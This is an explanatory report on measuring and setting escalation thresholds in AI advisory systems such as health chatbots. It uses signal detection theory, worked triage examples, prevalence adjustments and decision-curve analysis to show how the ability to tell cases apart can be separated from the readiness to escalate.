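# Measuring and calibrating escalation thresholds in AI advisory systems

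## What an escalation threshold is

An AI advisory system, such as a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, recommends what a person should do and leaves the action to that person. Most of its advice is routine, but it sometimes escalates to more urgent or more expert help by telling the user to go to the emergency department, showing the number of a crisis line, or passing the case to a human reviewer. The escalation threshold is how strong the evidence of need must be before the system escalates. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information during the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

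A 36-year-old man with asthma tells a chatbot that he is wheezing and has used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. The chatbot can suggest home care, a doctor's appointment or the emergency department. This case comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), where three physicians agreed that the emergency department was the right answer. Suppose the chatbot estimates a 20% probability of an emergency. If its escalation threshold is 10%, meaning it recommends the emergency department whenever the probability exceeds 10%, it tells him to go tonight. If the threshold is 50%, it recommends a doctor's appointment instead, even though its medical assessment is the same.

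Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) base their account of triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) on this separation in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They point out that two clinicians can agree on the probability of an emergency and still give different advice, because they weigh a missed emergency against a wasted trip differently. The same is true of two chatbots, or of one chatbot before and after an update.

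A hand-written symptom checker may contain its threshold as an explicit rule. A language model usually has no such rule, so its threshold describes a pattern across many replies. Yamin and colleagues infer it by asking a model for the probability in one query and the recommendation in another, then finding the probability cut-off that best reproduces the recommendations. Sometimes no single cut-off fits well, and the threshold is then only a rough summary of the model's behavior.

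Real advice also involves more than a yes-or-no choice. A scale that runs from home care to the emergency department has a threshold at every step, and the system can also ask for more information. In *CARE-Bench*'s example, a user writes only "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The benchmark's answer is to ask the questions that would settle how urgent the case is and to briefly address immediate safety. ChatGPT told the user to sit down and drink water, listed more than a dozen signs that would call for an ambulance, and put its questions at the end. Advice of the form "call 911 if" leaves the user to apply the threshold, which is hard to do while dizzy.

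### Hits, misses and false alarms

We consider only the emergency department threshold here and ignore the intermediate steps. Each case either needs escalation or does not, and the system either escalates it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. The hit rate is the share of cases needing escalation that the system escalates. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases not needing escalation that the system escalates.

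Two hypothetical assistants illustrate these rates. Assistant A catches 95% of emergencies and raises false alarms on 30% of the other cases. Assistant B catches 70% and raises false alarms on 5%. Both advise the same 10,000 people, of whom 100 have an emergency, so the prevalence, the share of all cases that need escalation, is 1%.

| Outcome | Emergency? | Escalated? | Assistant A | Assistant B |
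|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | yes | yes | 95 | 70 |
| Miss | yes | no | 5 | 30 |
| False alarm | no | yes | 2,970 | 495 |
| Correct rejection | no | no | 6,930 | 9,405 |

A sends 3,065 people to the emergency department and 95 of them needed to go, which makes its positive predictive value (the share of escalated cases that really needed it) 3.1%. B sends 565, of whom 70 needed to go, or 12.4%. Even B, the more reluctant assistant, is wrong about seven of every eight people it sends. With hit rate *H*, false-alarm rate *F* and prevalence *π*, the general formula is

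$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

and at low prevalence the second term of the denominator swamps the first. Raise the prevalence to 10%, as might happen on a line that takes calls only from people already worried enough to phone, and the same two assistants reach 26% and 61% with no change in their behaviour. A positive predictive value measured on a test set therefore says little about deployment unless the test set has the same share of emergencies. It seldom does: in the main analysis by Yamin and colleagues, 64 of 576 written cases were emergencies, about 11%.

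Overall accuracy is a misleading basis for choosing between A and B. B gives the right answer in 94.75% of cases and A in 70.25%, but a system that never escalated anybody would score 99%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the share of non-emergencies correctly left alone, avoids this problem but can't distinguish the two assistants, since both score 82.5%. Real models can also score alike while behaving differently. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 for two small open models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, on a test of when to call a software tool. The first rarely called the tool even where it should have, and the second called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separately measures how well a system tells cases apart (discrimination,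 d') and how readily it escalates (the criterion, c).

### Undertriage, overtriage and the reference standard

Medical studies more often report undertriage, which is recommending less urgent care than the case calls for, and overtriage, which is recommending more urgent care than it calls for. Both terms apply across the whole scale of urgency, including cases where emergency care is neither needed nor recommended. For example, it is undertriage to tell someone to see a doctor within weeks when they need one tomorrow, and overtriage to tell someone with a passing cold to book an appointment.

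Studies also use different denominators for undertriage. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews four studies of rule-based triage tools with real patients. It lists undertriage of 17.2% for a Finnish tool, which is 151 of all 877 patients, and 12.5% for an American one, which is 2 of the 16 patients who went to an emergency department. The American figure is a miss rate (100% minus the hit rate), whereas the Finnish figure also depends on the prevalence of cases that counted as needing care. The Finnish tool's hit rate was 62.6%, so it missed 37.4% of those cases, more than twice the listed undertriage figure.

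Calculating any of these rates requires a way to decide which cases really needed escalation, called the reference standard. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a set of reporting rules for studies of medical tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserves "gold standard" for a reference standard free of error. Few studies of advice have a gold standard. The four studies in the review by Alamoudi and colleagues used four different reference standards: a nurse's assessment, a physician's assessment, a nurse's advice by telephone, and whether the patient attended an emergency department within 48 hours. Attendance is arguably the least reliable of these, though it sounds the most objective. In that study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not attend within 48 hours, and using attendance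 as the standard counts all of them as false alarms, including any who should have gone but stayed at home. Attendance may also depend on what the tool advised, in which case the standard is not independent of the tool being assessed.

An expert panel has the opposite weakness, because the experts have a threshold of their own. Yamin and colleagues first counted as emergencies only the cases in which physicians unambiguously recommended the emergency department. In a second analysis, on a larger set of cases, they added those in which the physicians were torn between the emergency department and a visit within a day or two. The number of emergencies rose from 64 of 576 cases to 640 of 1,248. The hit rate of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, measures something different under each definition, and neither definition is wrong. Hit rates and false-alarm rates also change with the mix of patients.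 Bossuyt and colleagues call it well established that such rates are not fixed properties of a test, so assistant A's 95% depends on the people it advises as well as on A itself.

### "Sensitivity" and "calibration"

In medicine and machine learning, "sensitivity" means the hit rate, but in psychology it means d', the ability to tell cases apart wherever the threshold sits. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) lists the word, along with "bias" and "criterion", in a table of terms that mean different things in different fields. Lowering a threshold raises sensitivity in the medical sense but doesn't change it in the psychological sense. This report therefore uses "hit rate" for the medical quantity and "discrimination" for the psychological one.

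The meaning of "calibration" is less settled. In the older technical sense, a system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. Of the cases it gives a 20% chance of being emergencies, about one in five should turn out to be emergencies. Writers on triage also use the word for advice with the right level of urgency, as in *CARE-Bench*, which takes its name from "Calibrated Advice and Referral Evaluation". *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) uses it more broadly, to cover a model's failure to judge when to act, defer or seek help.

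The two meanings of calibration are probability calibration and setting the threshold, and a system can get either one right without the other. A system that assigned a 1% probability to every one of the 10,000 people above would have perfectly calibrated probabilities but no ability to tell anyone apart. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) makes the same objection to the standard calibration score for language models. A system can also report bad probabilities and still give sound advice. If the cases it rates at 40% turn out to be emergencies only 10% of the time, a cut-off of 40% on its own numbers is equivalent to a true 10% cut-off, provided that it ranks the cases in the right order.

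### Need and confidence

So far the threshold has been on the probability that the person needs help. In a second literature, "escalation" means that the system hands a case to a human when its confidence in its own answer is too low. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) study models that predict, say, whether a hotel guest will cancel or whether a lender approved a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. The idea is much older than language models. *READY or Not* (2026) traces it to Chow's classic rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes the later work on "learning to defer", which usually also models the human expert's performance, since a handover helps only if the reviewer does better than the system on the cases it hands over.

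Confusing the two kinds of threshold can be dangerous. Suppose the man with asthma has a 20% probability of an emergency. A system that must answer "emergency" or "no emergency" will answer "no emergency" with 80% confidence. If it hands over cases only when its confidence falls below 75%, no human sees his case and he stays at home. This rule sends the reviewer only cases where the probability of an emergency is between 25% and 75%. It misses people with a 10% or 20% chance of an emergency, whom a cautious threshold on need is meant to catch, because the system is confident in its answer about them.

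Raising a threshold on need produces fewer escalations, while raising a threshold on confidence produces more. These directions are easy to confuse. *Act or Escalate?* describes models that prefer escalating as having the lower threshold in its introduction but the higher one in its results. From here on, "escalation threshold" without a qualifier means the threshold on need, and "confidence threshold" means the threshold on confidence.

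### Where thresholds come from

Training is one source of an escalation threshold. OpenAI writes in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* that more than 260 physicians had commented on model outputs over 600,000 times, and that this work shaped how urgently the product encourages people to follow up with a clinician. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, reviewers also identify replies that should more directly encourage someone to seek care. Many such judgements can create a threshold without anyone writing down a number. Training can also shift the threshold by accident, or at least without any announced intention. Dong and colleagues compared two same-sized releases of one open model, Mistral-Small-24B, and found that one was reluctant to endorse an action that the evidence supported, while the other endorsed actions too readily.

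Instructions can also set the threshold. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes two ways of shaping how its chatbot Claude responds to users who mention suicide or self-harm: reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for suitable replies, and the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that the prompt, rather than the model's competence, set the threshold between "yes" and "no". One very small model answered "yes" on every trial, although its internal preference for "yes" over "no" still ranked the cases fairly well.

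Other thresholds are outside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation for particular kinds of harm and can trigger extra instructions to the model partway through. Product rules can also contain thresholds. ChatGPT Health can show a crisis-line banner separate from the written advice, and Anthropic has an internal procedure for concerns about a user's safety raised by user reports or third parties.

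If any one of these layers can escalate a case, two independent layers that each raise false alarms on 5% of ordinary cases will together raise them on 9.75%, and their combined hit rate will be at least that of the better layer. A test of the model alone through an API measures only one layer, and the product people use may escalate considerably more often.

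## Separating the ability to tell cases apart from the readiness to escalate

Signal detection theory can distinguish assistants A and B where balanced accuracy can't. Psychologists developed it to study perception. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) traces it to Gustav Fechner, who proposed in 1860 that how heavy a weight feels varies at random from one lift to the next, so a person's mistakes reveal how far apart two weights feel. Tanner and Swets studied how people detect a light on a uniformly lit background in *A decision-making theory of visual detection* (1954). Their companion paper, *The human use of information* (1954), reports two experiments in which observers tended towards the behaviour that maximises expected gain. David Green and John Swets set out the full theory in a 1966 book. Neil Macmillan and Douglas Creelman's *Detection Theory* is a widely used textbook,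 now in its third edition (2022), with Michael Hautus as first author.

### Evidence and the cut-off

The theory assumes that each case gives the system some evidence that help is needed, and that a single number can represent its strength. Emergencies produce more evidence on average than other cases, but the two groups overlap, since a heart attack can feel like indigestion and a panic attack can feel like a heart attack. The system escalates every case whose evidence exceeds a cut-off. The hit rate is the share of emergencies above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other cases above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. A system can catch more emergencies and raise fewer false alarms only if the two groups overlap less.

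In the standard version of the theory, the evidence in each group follows a bell curve (a normal distribution), and both curves have the same standard deviation, which is the unit of distance. The function *z*(*p*) gives the number of standard deviations above the mean you have to go for a share *p* of the curve to lie below you. Half the curve lies below the mean, so *z*(50%) is 0, while *z*(95%) is 1.645 and *z*(5%) is −1.645.

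A's hit rate of 95% therefore puts its cut-off 1.645 standard deviations below the average emergency, and its false-alarm rate of 30% puts the same cut-off 0.524 above the average non-emergency. The two averages must be 2.169 apart, and that distance is d'. The criterion, c, is how far the cut-off lies above the midpoint between the averages. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-alarm rate,

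$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A d' of zero means that the system can't tell the groups apart at all. A negative c means that its threshold for escalating is low, and a positive c means that the threshold is high. The table adds a third hypothetical assistant with the same d' and its cut-off at the midpoint.

| Assistant | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c | Accuracy if half the cases are emergencies |
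|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 1.645 | −0.524 | 2.17 | −0.56 | 82.5% |
| B | 70% | 5% | 0.524 | −1.645 | 2.17 | +0.56 | 82.5% |
| Midway | 86% | 14% | 1.085 | −1.085 | 2.17 | 0 | 86% |

A and B are equally good at telling emergencies from other cases. Their accuracies match because their cut-offs lie equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides of it. The midway assistant scores higher but is no better at medicine, so a difference in accuracy can come from the threshold rather than from ability. In OECS's example of a face-recognition test, one person scores 84% and another 74%, although both have a d' of 2.0. The second says "old" too readily, to 98% of the faces seen before and 50% of the new ones.

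*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes a 1949 address to the Radiological Society of North America about radiologists who classified the same X-ray differently. The disagreement went unexplained until researchers found that it arose partly because the radiologists differed in how readily they called an image positive. Radiologists were then instructed to go through all the images with a low threshold and re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

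Readers who compare published values of c should check the sign, because some authors leave the minus sign out of the formula. OECS uses both conventions. Its text gives a c of −1 to the person who says "old" too readily, but the formula for its tables has no minus sign.

The criterion is also on a different scale from the probability thresholds of 10% and 50% in the example of the man with asthma. The ratio of the heights of the two bell curves at the cut-off, which Stanislaw and Todorov call β, links the two scales. Its natural logarithm equals c times d', so β is about 0.30 for A and 3.4 for B. Multiplying β by the odds of an emergency before anything is known about the case gives the odds at the cut-off. At a prevalence of 1%, A escalates once the probability of an emergency passes about 0.3%, and B once it passes about 3.3%. At a prevalence of 10%, the same two cut-offs correspond to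 about 3% and 27%. A system that keeps the same c when it moves to a new group of users can therefore end up with a very different probability threshold.

### The ROC curve and scales with several levels

Each operating point is a dot on a graph with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Moving the threshold while d' stays fixed traces out the ROC curve, and all three assistants in the table lie on the same curve. The area under it runs from 0.5 for a system that can't discriminate to 1 for a perfect one. This area equals the probability that the system finds more evidence in a random emergency than in a random non-emergency. Under the standard assumptions, the difference in evidence between two such cases has a mean of d' and a standard deviation of √2, so the area is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *z* and turns distances back into shares.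 For A and B this gives 0.94. The area is useful for comparing discrimination, but publishing it alone does not disclose the threshold.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe how to get several points on the curve from one test by asking for a rating instead of a yes or no. A scale with *r* ratings gives *r* − 1 points, so advice with four levels of urgency has three thresholds. The next table shows what a hypothetical assistant tells 100 people with an emergency and 100 people without one. Each rate includes everyone who got that advice or more urgent advice.

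| Advice | Emergencies | Other cases | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 70 | 5 | 70% | 5% | +0.56 |
| Doctor within a day or two | 16 | 9 | 86% | 14% | 0 |
| Doctor within weeks | 9 | 16 | 95% | 30% | −0.56 |
| Home care | 5 | 70 | | | |

This assistant behaves like B if escalation means the emergency department, and like A if it means any doctor. Joining the three points with straight lines gives an area of 0.915, less than the 0.94 under the smooth curve. Stanislaw and Todorov warn that straight lines generally underestimate discrimination.

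The table covers only whether a case is an emergency. Triage studies often also test whether the system recognises people who need a doctor within weeks. That involves a different set of cases to catch, so it needs its own d' and c. A system could set a sensible threshold for sending people to the emergency department and still send too many people with colds to a doctor.

### Hit rates of 0% or 100%

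If a system escalates every emergency in a test, *z*(*H*) is infinite and neither d' nor c has a usable value. This happens easily when a test contains few emergencies. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, compared two common remedies. The log-linear rule adds 0.5 to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), whether or not any rate is 0% or 100%. The other rule changes only those extreme rates, replacing 100% with 1 − 1/(2*N*) and 0% with 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of cases used to calculate the rate.

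Hautus simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of true d', threshold and number of trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated d', while the other rule could underestimate or overestimate it. The bias was largest for extreme thresholds. With a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, the other rule gave an average d' of only 0.56.

Under the log-linear rule, d' and c still depend heavily on the size of the test. A system that escalates all of 20 emergencies and 16 of 80 other cases gets a corrected d' of 2.81 and a c of −0.58. If it escalates all of 200 emergencies and 160 of 800 other cases, the observed rates are the same, but d' becomes 3.65 and c becomes −0.98. Unequal group sizes can also make a system appear to discriminate when it does not. A system that never escalates anyone gets a d' of 0.52 on the test with 20 emergencies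 and 80 other cases. Reporting the raw counts alongside d' and c is safer. Hautus recommends using ratings where possible, because adjacent levels can be merged until no rate is extreme.

### When the assumptions fail

A single hit rate and false-alarm rate aren't enough to tell whether the two bell curves have the same spread, but ratings are. Plotting *z*(*H*) against *z*(*F*) for each threshold should give a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the non-emergencies divided by that of the emergencies. The four-level assistant above has a slope of 1, as the standard theory requires. Cacioli found slopes between 0.52 and 0.84 in three small language models answering factual questions, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory. Those questions weren't about escalation, but unequal spreads are plausible there too, because emergencies range from obvious to barely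 noticeable.

With a slope of 0.6, a system might catch 88% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 30% and, after someone raises its threshold, 70% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its d' would appear to rise from 1.7 to 2.2 although only the threshold moved. A corrected measure, d_a, uses the slope *s* to remove this effect:

$$d_a = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1+s^2}}\,[z(H) - s\,z(F)]$$

It is about 1.8 at both thresholds. (Cacioli's paper prints *s* in front of *z*(*H*) instead, which doesn't remove the effect.) OECS recommends d_a or the area under the ROC curve when the spreads differ.

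The theory also treats evidence as a single quantity with one cut-off. A chatbot might be as ready to escalate as A when the complaint is physical but as reluctant as B when it concerns mental health. Its d' would be 2.17 on each kind of complaint, and its threshold would be far from neutral on both. But on a test with equal numbers of each, its combined hit rate would be 82.5% and its combined false-alarm rate 17.5%. These rates give a d' of 1.87 and a c of 0, so the chatbot would look neutral and slightly less capable than it is. Calculating the measures separately for each kind of complaint would reveal the two thresholds, but only if someone thinks to divide the cases that way.

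A cut-off that varies from case to case has a similar effect. Rosner and Kochanski (2009) say the assumption of a fixed cut-off is often challenged, and derive a model that allows it to vary. If A's cut-off varied at random with a standard deviation half that of the evidence, its measured d' would fall from 2.17 to about 1.94. Language models often give different replies to the same message, so some of what looks like poor discrimination in them may be due to a varying cut-off.

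Finally, c reflects any habit that affects the answer. Dong and colleagues point out that this includes a preference for the word "no" over "yes", which is unrelated to how much evidence a model requires.

### Why values of c from different tests don't compare

The zero point of c is the midpoint between the average emergency and the average non-emergency in a particular test, so it moves when the test's author chooses harder or easier cases. The table below covers three tests of one system, with the cut-off fixed at 1.5 on the system's own scale of evidence.

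| Cases in the test | Average emergency | Average non-emergency | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear on both sides | 3.0 | 0 | 93% | 7% | 3.0 | 0 |
| Alarming non-emergencies | 3.0 | 1.5 | 93% | 50% | 1.5 | −0.75 |
| Subtle emergencies | 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 7% | 1.5 | +0.75 |

The same system looks neutral, then eager, then reluctant to escalate because the difficulty of the cases within each group changes. Changing the share of emergencies would not have this effect, because the hit rate is calculated only from emergencies and the false-alarm rate only from non-emergencies. A chatbot can therefore look eager on a written test full of textbook heart attacks and reluctant on a test of vague early symptoms. Comparing several systems on one test is much safer, since they all face the same cases.

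Dong and colleagues tried to set a common zero point for the criterion, c. They wrote questions about whether to use a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and computed by rule how much each action would help, so that the boundary between "yes" and "no" is the same for every model. Across 18 open models, c on these questions had almost no correlation with c on When2Call, a test of when to call a software tool (r = −0.01). The correlation was also near zero on two other tests. It was 0.51 on a fourth, but that figure rested on only three models. One likely reason for the weak correlations is that the tests contain different mixes of cases. Another is that a model may really have different thresholds for household tools and software, in which case no common scale would make the values agree.

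### Rare cases and human thresholds

Prevalence doesn't enter the formula for c, but it changes how people behave. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists now call the low-prevalence effect. In a later experiment by Wolfe's group, people searched simulated airport X-rays for guns and knives, and missed a considerably larger share when 2% of bags contained one than when 50% did. The main cause was a stricter criterion for reporting a weapon, with little change in discrimination. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that people also give up searching sooner, which explains part of the effect.

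Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade report on a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe, says that readers missed 30% of cancers mixed into their ordinary clinical work and 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The effect also occurs with video. In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether they contained a hazard. The share of hazards people missed was more than twice as high when 4% of the videos contained one as when 50% did. Telling people about the effect beforehand did not remove it. Letting them correct their answers didn't either, so slips of the finger can't explain it.

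The direction of the shift depends on feedback. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) asked people whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue, and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling them. People who learned after each answer whether they were right became less willing to say "blue", while people without feedback became more willing. The ability to tell the colors apart barely changed in either group. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people with feedback notice their false alarms, while people without it notice only that they keep giving the same answer.

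A person reviewing the cases assistant A escalates would find a real emergency in about 3% of them, close to the rate in the road experiment. Whether that reviewer would gradually start to miss emergencies probably depends on whether anyone tells them what happened to the patients. These experiments are only indirect evidence, though, because judging a glimpse of a road differs from reading a conversation. They are even weaker evidence about a language model that handles each conversation separately, because it has no recent cases to adapt to.

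Remedies for the low-prevalence effect have had mixed success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also raised false alarms, as one would expect from a lower threshold. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports that the effect shrank sharply in three experiments in which people had to pick out the item most like a target, whether or not a target was there. In this task people compare items with each other, so they have less need to apply a threshold.

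The reluctance is not obviously a mistake, because a higher threshold gives more correct answers overall when targets are rare. But Kosovicheva and colleagues note that, in decision theory, the best criterion depends on both the frequency of targets and the payoffs of each outcome. A baggage screener who becomes reluctant may be minimising total errors, even though one missed gun matters more than many needless searches.

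## Where the threshold should sit

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to raise a false alarm. Count a false alarm as one unit of cost and a missed emergency as *R* units, so that *R* is the cost ratio. For a person whose probability of an emergency is *p*, not escalating costs *pR* on average and escalating costs 1 − *p*. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

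$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}$$

If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a wasted trip, the threshold is a 1 in 11 chance of an emergency, or about 9%, and if the two are equally bad, it is 50%. The man with asthma had a 20% chance of an emergency, so sending him to the emergency department is the better advice if a missed emergency is more than four times as bad as a wasted trip.

The harm of a miss is only the part of the illness's harm that escalation would have prevented. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example using a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. It puts the chance of death or severe illness at 95% after a missed cancer, 15% after a treated one and 5% after unnecessary surgery. Catching a cancer therefore lowers that chance by 80 percentage points, and a false alarm raises it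 by 5. The ratio is 16, so the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. In the paper's data, this threshold catches 98% of cancers. The threshold that minimises the number of errors is 31% and catches only 88%, because minimising errors gives a missed cancer the same weight as unnecessary surgery.

The threshold should therefore be lower when help is more effective. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents a tenth of heart attacks and gives 1% of users an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the user's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevented a fifth of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

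Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine in 1975. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* points out that it also covers decisions other than treatment, such as referral to a higher level of care. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) give the original formula as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. They also warn against double counting. If "emergency" means an illness that will end badly without fast care, the probability of an emergency already includes the chance of a bad ending, so multiplying the harm of a miss by that chance counts it twice.

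Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of a test, which creates two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is in between. The easiest test for a chatbot is to ask a question. A user who writes only "I feel dizzy" probably falls between the two thresholds until their answers move the probability out of that range.

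### Why the best operating point moves with prevalence

Assistants A and B, which catch 95% and 70% of emergencies at false-alarm rates of 30% and 5%, show what the cost ratio decides. Among 10,000 people with 100 emergencies, A misses 25 fewer emergencies than B and raises 2,475 more false alarms, or 99 for each extra emergency it catches. A is therefore better only if a miss is worth more than 99 false alarms. At 10% prevalence A misses 250 fewer and raises 2,250 more, so the switch comes at 9. In general, A becomes the better choice when

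$$R > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{F_A - F_B}{H_A - H_B}$$

A is 25 percentage points above B on both rates, so the second fraction is 1 and the switch point is the odds against an emergency. Someone who considers one miss as bad as 50 false alarms should choose B for the general public and A for a telephone line that only worried people call.

The rule *p* > 1/(1+*R*) doesn't depend on prevalence, but the evidence needed to meet it does. The same symptoms imply a lower probability of an emergency where emergencies are rarer, so it takes stronger evidence to reach the same threshold. Suppose that *R* is ten and that someone can move the cut-off of a system with the same discrimination as A and B. At 1% prevalence, the one-in-eleven threshold gives a hit rate of 51% and a false-alarm rate of 1.6%. At 10% prevalence, it gives 87% and 15%. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) say in *Psychological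 Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that the cut-off on the evidence should generally become more lenient as the condition becomes more common or more important to catch.

B catches 19 more emergencies per 10,000 people, but it also raises about 335 more false alarms, or about 18 for each extra emergency caught. Anyone who finds a 51% hit rate negligent and prefers B is therefore treating a missed emergency as more than 18 times as bad as a false alarm, not ten times. Working through the consequences like this is a useful check on a ratio chosen in the abstract.

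The system's probabilities have to be accurate for the people it serves. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) separates two adjustments. The relative harm of each kind of error sets the threshold, while a change in prevalence calls for correcting the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose a system's probabilities are accurate on a test set with one emergency for every eight other cases, the mix in the main analysis by Yamin and colleagues, and it gives a case a 50% probability of being an emergency. If the system then advises a public with one emergency for every 99 other cases, the odds for that case fall by a factor of 99/8 and the correct probability is 7.5%, below the one-in-eleven threshold. The correction assumes that emergencies look the same in both places and differ only in how common they are. Flores and colleagues also note that probabilities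 need to be accurate only around the threshold. If cases rated at 80% are really at 95%, the advice is the same.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts hits and false alarms on one scale. For a threshold probability *p* and *N* people, of whom the system correctly escalates *TP* and wrongly escalates *FP*, it is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

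The factor *p*/(1−*p*) equals 1/*R*, so when *R* is 10, ten false alarms cancel one hit. Vickers and Elkin introduced the measure in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), along with the decision curve, a graph of net benefit against the threshold. The graph normally includes escalating everyone and escalating no one for comparison. The table below gives the net benefit of A and B at 1% prevalence, in hits per 10,000 people.

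| Cost ratio | Threshold | A | B | Escalate everyone | Escalate no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | −499 | −29 | −1,880 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.1% | −202 | 21 | −890 | 0 |
| 99 | 1% | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.33% | 85 | 68 | 67 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.05% | 94 | 70 | 95 | 0 |

Below a cost ratio of about 7, staying silent is better than using either assistant. B is best from there to 99, A is best from 99 to about 1,390, and above that sending everybody is best. A and B give only yes-or-no answers, so their hits and false alarms are the same in every row. For a system that outputs probabilities, each point on a decision curve applies a different threshold to them, so the hits and false alarms change along the curve.

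Decision curves have a reputation for being hard to read. Vickers and colleagues, who recall presenters showing one and then admitting they did not understand it, suggest labelling the axes "benefit" and "preference". In their example, a doctor who would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10% and treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

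*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison to two checks. A system beats escalating no one if its positive predictive value is above the threshold. It beats escalating everyone if the share of emergencies among the people it did not escalate is below the threshold. If missing an emergency is ten times as bad as escalating unnecessarily, the threshold is 9.1%. A then fails the first check, with a positive predictive value of 3.1%, and B passes it with 12.4%. Both easily pass the second.

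A cut-off can pass both checks and still be in the wrong place, because a positive predictive value is an average over clear and doubtful cases. The most doubtful cases B escalates have only a 3.3% probability of being emergencies. Raising B's cut-off to one in eleven would increase its net benefit from 21 to 35. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer. Women at or above its cut-off have an average risk of 9%, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of 1%.

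Net benefit also penalises miscalibrated probabilities, which the area under the ROC curve does not measure. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The ranking of patients, and therefore the area, stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of dangerous cancer is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second line to the graph, showing the net benefit the same model would have with perfectly calibrated probabilities. The gap between the lines shows how much net benefit recalibration alone could add.

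Millard and colleagues also compare decision curves with cost curves, similar graphs from computer science that plot losses instead of benefits. At any single threshold, net benefit and the loss on the Brier curve, the closest type of cost curve, give the same model the better score. Adding up results across thresholds can put a different model ahead on each measure. Net benefit holds the loss from a miss constant and varies the loss from a false alarm, whereas the Brier curve holds the sum of the two losses constant. Neither assumption is generally true, and Millard and colleagues advise working out the losses for the situation at hand.

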